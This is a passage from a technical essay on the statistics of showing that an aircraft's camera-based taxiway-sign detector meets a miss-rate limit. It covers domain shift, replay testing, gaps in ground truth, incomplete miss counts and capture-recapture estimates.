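New routes change the mix at once, on a date the airline knows in advance. They also bring new signs, some of which may be faded or badly placed. The old record provides evidence about those signs only to the extent that they resemble signs already in it.

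The mix of conditions changes with the seasons. If all the snow on the present routes fell in one month, it would affect 12% of that month's encounters, and the miss rate for the month would be 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times the limit. The yearly average would still meet the limit, at 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, but crews would have much less protection that month than on average. One year of data contains only one winter, and the next may be snowier.

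Over time, camera lenses get scratched and sensors grow noisier. Pai assumes a working, calibrated and stably mounted camera, but Kaakai and colleagues include deterioration over time among the parameters that a domain can specify. If wear raised every miss rate by 10% a year, the overall rate on the present routes would exceed the limit during the fourth year, but data from new cameras would not reveal this increase. If the airline fitted all its cameras at about the same time, they would all deteriorate together. Comparing aircraft with cameras of different ages would reveal the trend sooner, so engineers should record the camera's age with every encounter.

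The system itself can change how crews behave, and silent running cannot reveal such changes. If crews come to trust the alerts, they may taxi faster. At 30 knots, the system has 1.2 seconds to detect a sign before the pilot has to react. At 35 knots, the reaction and braking distances add up to 81 metres, which leaves 4 of the 85 metres, or 0.2 seconds, for detection. The camera would deliver about two images in that time, and the system needs six detections to confirm a sign, so the alert would come too late even if the network recognised the sign in every image. Crews who trust the system may also look out less, and a failure of the alert might then no longer count as minor.

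### Retraining and replay

A retrained network starts without a record of its own, but using the old version's 28 misses in 200,000 encounters directly as a Bayesian prior makes the result look more certain than it is. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) gives this warning for engineered systems in general. Suppose the new version misses signs three times as often, with 6 misses in its first 15,000 encounters, a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴. Adding these to the old record gives 34 misses in 215,000 encounters, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which hides most of the increase. If the engineers give the old record a twentieth of its weight, the estimate is 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. The paper recommends asking experts how much the change is likely to have affected reliability, and notes that uncertainty about this often outweighs the old data.

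Engineers can test a new classifier on images recorded during earlier flights instead of flying again. They can't test a redesigned camera this way, because the new hardware itself has to be exposed to cold and vibration. At a tenth of a second per encounter, one computer could replay all 200,000 encounters in under six hours, compared with 11 months of flying.

Replay also allows a more sensitive comparison, because both versions are tested on the same signs. Suppose the new version detects ten of the 28 signs that the old one missed, but misses two that the old one detected, for a total of 20 misses. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as favourable to the new one as ten to two would occur only 1.9% of the time. If each version had flown its own 200,000 encounters, with 28 misses for the old one and 20 for the new one, the corresponding figure would be about 16%. The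 engineers can also examine the two new misses. If both occurred in snow, the new version may be worse on the northern routes even though it is better overall.

### The limits of replay

Developers would most like to train on the 28 missed signs, but these signs also make the hardest test, and the same sign can't be used for both. If the developers set aside half of the archive before training and the new version misses none of the 100,000 signs in that half, the upper bound on its miss rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the archive's mix of conditions.

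The archive becomes a less reliable test the more developers reuse it. Suppose they try 20 versions, all with a miss rate exactly at the limit, on an archive of 15,000 encounters. Each version has a 5% chance of passing with no misses. If their misses were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 64%. Versions of one network tend to miss the same signs, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

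Engineers can correct for repeated attempts on the same archive if they plan ahead. To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass below 5% across 20 attempts, they must limit the chance to 0.25% per attempt, which takes 30,000 clean encounters instead of 15,000. This simple correction works if an independent group holds the archive and tells the developers only whether a version passed. Once the developers learn which signs a version missed, they can adjust the next version to those signs. The correction then no longer holds, and they need new flights.

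Replay is also limited to what the aircraft recorded. It can't test a new camera, because the archive contains only the old camera's images, and it can't cover airports or weather missing from the archive. It also can't show how the flight would have continued if the system had behaved differently. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this problem for a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, including how other road users would have reacted, and the answer depends on their model.

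When the old version's sign alert sounds, the crew brakes, so the remaining images come from an aircraft that is slowing down. In replay, a new version that takes longer to recognise the sign gets more images than it would have had if its own alert had been in use, so its late detection may look like a success. Archives from silent running avoid this problem, except for a version that steers the aircraft, which engineers would have to test in a simulator or on new flights.

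### What would justify a transfer

To apply an old result to the northern routes, engineers need the expected mix of conditions there and enough encounters in each condition that contributes much to the total. They also need evidence that the network performs similarly in snow at different airports. They can test this with existing data by estimating miss rates from 59 airports and predicting the rate at the sixtieth. Comparing missed signs would show little because there are only 28, but a network that misses one image in ten provides plenty of missed images to compare. Engineers have no reason to trust the predictions for new airports if they fail at these ones. If the predictions succeed, a short silent run on the new routes can check the mix of conditions and the image miss rate there before crews begin to use the alerts.

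In this example, the estimated miss rate for the northern routes is almost twice the limit, which is evidence against the transfer. The airline could still use the detector there if it excluded snow from the operational design domain. On the remaining 95% of encounters, the estimated miss rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Crews would have to know that the system gives them no protection in snow.

The best evidence for a new version is a replay on encounters that its developers have never seen, using the same camera and image processing and enough data to check each important condition separately. A silent run should follow, because the archive may no longer resemble current flights. Salako and Muhammad mention methods for applying evidence from before a change to the changed system if engineers can assume that the change was an improvement, but they can't take this for granted after retraining.

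The result should also come with a statement of when it is valid. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that a reliability claim specify the version, the conditions of use and the changes that call for a new assessment. A claim for the sign detector could specify one version of the network and one camera model, and require a new assessment if more than 1% of encounters involve snow, cameras pass a stated age or aircraft taxi faster than 30 knots.

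## Can every failure in the record be found?

The calculations so far assume that the number of missed signs is known, but someone first has to find them. A failed camera goes to the workshop for repair, whereas an aircraft keeps taxiing after its system misses a sign, so the miss may go unrecorded.

A false alarm is easier to trace than a missed sign because the log contains the time of the alert, and an engineer can look at the images from that moment. In approved use, the crew may also report the alert after looking for a sign and seeing none. In silent running, the crew hears nothing, but engineers can still use the log. A missed sign leaves no such entry, so engineers need an independent source that shows a sign was there.

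### Sources of ground truth

Every available source has gaps, and the most harmful ones are those where the classifier is weak too.

| Source | What it misses | Where it tends to fail together with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| People reviewing the images | Small, distant or half-hidden objects | Glare, rain or a dirty lens, because both work from the same picture |
| Airport map and aircraft position | Signs that are new or have moved | Rebuilt areas, whose signs may also be absent from the training images |
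| Transponder data (for traffic) | Aircraft that transmit nothing | Gliders and ultralights, which are also small in the image |
| A second sensor | Whatever it cannot sense (radar cannot read a sign) | Conditions that affect both sensors, such as heavy snow |
| Crew reports | Misses that the crew don't notice or don't mention | Low sun and fog, when the crew may not see the sign either |

Human review is the usual standard, but people overlook a lot. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had experts recheck four widely used collections of street scenes and everyday photographs. The original labels left out 11% to 42% of the visible objects, although the highest figure includes regions the labellers had deliberately ignored. Annotators searched each image three times to produce the new labels, but still missed 4% to 12% of the objects. Most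 of the omitted objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together. A reviewer looking for one kind of sign should do better, but these figures give no reason to expect an error rate near 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Large objects can go unlabelled too. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public driving dataset, including some unlabelled vehicles that were close by and clearly visible. Reviewers may also lean towards an answer suggested to them. Penquitt and colleagues found this bias in some collections but little or none in another. It would be safest not to show reviewers the sign detector's output.

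Distance and haze make labelling harder in aviation. *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course* (2021) reports that even marking the centre of a distant aircraft is subjective, because its outline can blur into the background. Automatic labelling also makes errors. In *Runway vs. Taxiway*, Ganeriwala and Bhattacharyya (2025) adapted a program for labelling taxiway markings to work on runways, but it still often labelled the horizon or the background as markings.

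An airport map doesn't depend on the image. If the aircraft records its position, a computer can list every mapped sign the aircraft passed and check whether the detector confirmed it. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) describes a similar method for runways, which projects the surveyed corners into the image. According to the paper, errors in the aircraft's position and objects in front of the runway can make the result inaccurate.

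The survey can also be wrong. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) started from an open database of runway corners and found that the positions were usually off by a few metres, and by more where someone had repainted the markings. These errors made the labels unusable, so the team corrected the positions with a neural network trained on 500 hand-labelled images. As a result, another model's mistakes could enter the reference data.

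A position error of a few metres matters less for the sign detector, which only has to report that a sign is there. A 3-metre error would shift the start of the detection window by two of the 12 images, which could change the result only on a borderline approach. A bigger problem is a sign that workers removed last week but that is still on the map, because the detector would be marked as missing a sign that is no longer there.

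For a traffic detector, the natural reference is ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast positions obtained from satellite navigation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder. *Stone Soup* (2025) also lists problems with coverage, decoding, validating the satellite positions, and false aircraft that an attacker could broadcast. Timing introduces further error because reports arrive only about once a second, and roughly half of them repeat the previous velocity, according to *An Assessment of the Triangulation Capabilities of a Multi-Site All-Sky Infrared Camera* (2026). An aircraft flying at 100 knots covers 51 metres in a second, which is about 3 degrees across the camera's view if it passes a kilometre away. A correct detection may therefore not line up with the last reported position.

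A second sensor can find aircraft that transmit nothing, but it makes errors of its own. Airport surface radar, for example, needs no transponder, but *Deep4Air* (2020) notes that it can mistake ground vehicles for aircraft.

Crew reports are probably the weakest source. Pilots who saw the sign have little reason to report that the detector missed it, and pilots who also overlooked the sign can't report the miss unless they end up in the closed area. In silent running, pilots can't report misses because they never learn what the detector did.

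### Missing misses and false ones

Cima and colleagues describe a training label as the true value plus a small amount of noise from measurement or annotation. That description suits a distance or an angle, but a label for whether a sign is present is either right or wrong. With a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, a few wrong labels can outnumber the real misses.

Suppose first that only some misses come to light. If a share d of them does, and each has the same chance, a clean record has to be longer by a factor of 1/d:

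```
clean encounters needed ≈ 3 / (d × 2 × 10⁻⁴)
```

| Share of misses found | Clean encounters needed | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15,000 | 25 days |
| 30% | 50,000 | 83 days |
| 10% | 150,000 | 250 days |
| 1% | 1.5 million | 6.8 years |

The extra flying is feasible if crews report 30% of misses, but the engineers have to know the reporting rate. If crews report only 10%, 50,000 encounters without a report support a limit no lower than 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is three times too high.

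To measure the share of misses that crews report, engineers need a set of misses they know about from another source. If crews had reported 30 of 100 such misses, the 95% lower bound on the share would be about 22%, and the test would grow to about 67,000 encounters. But a detector at the maximum allowed miss rate misses 100 signs in 500,000 encounters. Engineers who had complete ground truth for that many encounters could calculate the miss rate directly, without the crew reports.

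*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) deals with a related quantity, the proportion of dangerous failures that a monitor catches during operation. This proportion also has to be estimated from a sample. In the paper's example, the monitor catches 85 failures in the sample, which supports a proportion of only about 30% at a confidence level of 99.99%.

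The share of failures overlooked is easier to measure for reviewers than for crews. Engineers can mix approaches where the map confirms a sign but the detector missed it in most images into the reviewers' work, and count how many signs the reviewers overlook. These should be hard approaches, because reviewers who overlook 4% of signs in general might overlook 70% of those the detector missed. The test would then need 50,000 encounters, compared with about 15,600 if they overlooked 4% of those signs too.

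The opposite error adds false misses to the count. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 encounters, the map shows a sign that is no longer there. In 15,000 encounters, the comparison then counts about 15 misses where the detector correctly reported no sign, while a detector at the limit adds only 3 real ones. The apparent miss rate is 1.2 × 10⁻³, six times the limit. Even a perfect detector would have only about a one in three million chance of producing a record with no misses.

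Subtracting the expected 15 from the total doesn't help much, because a count of 18 typically varies by about 4, which is more than the number of real misses. Having someone look at all 18 recordings is better and takes minutes. But if engineers recheck only the apparent misses, every correction lowers the detector's count of misses. Signs that both the detector and the reference overlooked stay uncounted, because nobody has a reason to open those recordings.

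### Recordings that start with an alarm

Saving video only when the detector or the crew raises an alarm reduces storage, but the archive then omits the misses that the crew didn't report. It contains only the signs that the detector found, its false alarms and the reported misses, so labelling the archive can't find the rest. In a year, a detector at the limit misses about 44 of the fleet's 219,000 signs. If crews report 30% of those, the archive contains 13 misses and lacks the other 31, and the estimated miss rate would be 6 × 10⁻⁵.

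Something similar can happen with traffic data. For *TartanAviation*, Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues (2024) collected 3.1 million images at an airport near Pittsburgh with cameras that started when an aircraft transmitting ADS-B came within 8 kilometres. A detector proposed the labels, and the team filtered out detections more than 100 pixels from a transmitted position. An aircraft that transmitted nothing could not start the cameras. If one was in view anyway, the filter would remove a correct detection of it as false, though the people who then checked the labels frame by frame could restore it. The procedure is sensible for collecting training images, but a miss rate calculated from such data would apply only to traffic near an aircraft that transmits.

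The aircraft could record more failures with a more sensitive trigger, which would save every approach on which the network detects a sign in at least one image, even if the system never confirms the sign. In the beta-binomial model with a 10% miss rate per image and a correlation of 0.1, fewer than one missed sign in 1,000 would escape this trigger. With a correlation of 0.5, about 15% would escape. The trigger would never catch a sign that the network does not recognise in any image, which is the kind of failure engineers most need to know about.

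Random audits close this gap. A computer picks moments in advance and saves the images from them, whatever the detector does. Reviewers then search the images for signs. If the audit covers 10% of encounters and the reviewers overlook no misses, it finds 10% of misses. The table above then applies, except that the engineers don't have to estimate the 10%, because they chose it.

The review time depends on whether reviewers know where to look. Suppose that each flight includes 20 minutes of taxiing, or 1,000 clips of 1.2 seconds, and that two of those clips contain a sign. A record with 15,000 sign encounters would then contain 7.5 million clips. At five seconds per clip, one person would need 10,400 hours, or about six years of work, to review them all. If a map shows where the signs are, reviewers need to check only the 15,000 clips in which a sign should appear, which would take 21 hours.

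The map would still need an audit. Checking 150,000 random clips from elsewhere would take another 208 hours. If none contained a sign, the map would lack at most about 1% of signs, at 95% confidence. But if the detector missed all of that 1%, its miss rate would be 50 times the limit.

*Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (2014) describes an audit of only the images in which a detector reported nothing. Reviewers check these images at random until they have found a set number of objects, then scale up to estimate how many the detector missed in total. For a sign detector at the limit, reviewers would need to check about 2.5 million clips to find a single missed sign, so the method is better suited to detectors that miss far more often.

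### Two detectors with the same blind spot

The detector exposes some gaps in the map by raising an alert where the map shows no sign. Only signs that are both missing from the map and undetected remain unknown, and their number can be estimated.

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of registers of rooftop solar panels, traces the same idea in demography and epidemiology, where it combines two incomplete counts of one population. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) gives a version for two inspectors looking for defects. With detectors A and B in place of the inspectors, the estimate is

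```
missed by both ≈ (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both
```

If A and B are independent, B finds the same share of the signs A missed as of the signs A found. Setting those two shares equal gives the formula.

Suppose aircraft pass 200,000 signs. The onboard detector, A, misses 40 of them. B, a second network that engineers run on the stored images, misses 1,000. In the last column, 30 of A's misses happen in low sun, where B fails too.

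| | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Actually missed by both | 0 | 30 |
| Found only by A | 1,000 | 970 |
| Found only by B | 40 | 10 |
| Found by both | 198,960 | 198,990 |
| Estimate of signs missed by both | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Estimated miss rate of A | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The shared blind spot makes A appear four times better than it is. It also lowers the estimated number of signs missed by both detectors, because B finds fewer of A's misses and the two seem to agree more. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) derives estimates of this kind by assuming that every item is equally easy to find, and cautions against that assumption. It fails for any two detectors that use the same camera, because signs in low sun are harder for both to find.

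Once someone has checked that B's detections are correct, the ten misses it found are real even if the two networks' errors are dependent. A second network is therefore more useful for showing that a detector exceeds its limit than for showing that the detector meets it. An airport map is a better source for comparison, though a newly installed sign of an unusual design could be missing from the map and also hard for the detector to recognise.

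### Which misses count

Even with perfect ground truth, engineers have to decide what counts as a miss. Suppose the network recognises a sign in only 4 of the first 12 images and in every image after that. At 30 knots, the alert comes too late for the crew to stop in time. At 15 knots, reaction and braking take 28 of the 85 metres. This leaves more than seven seconds for detection, so the late alert does no harm. Both approaches are failures if a miss is defined as "no confirmation in the first 12 images", but only the faster one is a failure if it is defined as "no alert in time to stop".

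The second definition fits the fault tree better because the limit applies to missing alerts. A definition for single images can be stricter than the crew needs. Pai counts an image as a miss if the network detects the sign but misplaces the box around it, even though the crew might get the same alert. Durand and colleagues call the failure of their runway detector "runway not detected", which doesn't specify how late a detection can come before it counts as a failure.

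Deciding whether to count harmless misses is harder. The limit is lenient only because pilots are expected to see the signs themselves, so leaving out an approach on which the pilots saw the sign and braked on their own would take credit for their vigilance twice.

Engineers should settle the definition before they count misses, because the test result often depends on a few cases. Suppose the detector gives no timely alert in 9 of 50,000 encounters. The 95% upper bound on its miss rate is then 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the detector fails. If someone later decides to exclude five of the misses because snow partly covered the signs, four remain, the bound drops to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, and the detector passes.

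Excluding missed signs that were buried in snow may be justified, since nobody could read them. But the exclusion has to apply also to snow-covered signs that the detector found, and the result then doesn't cover such signs. The person who decides which encounters to exclude should review the images without knowing whether the detector gave an alert.
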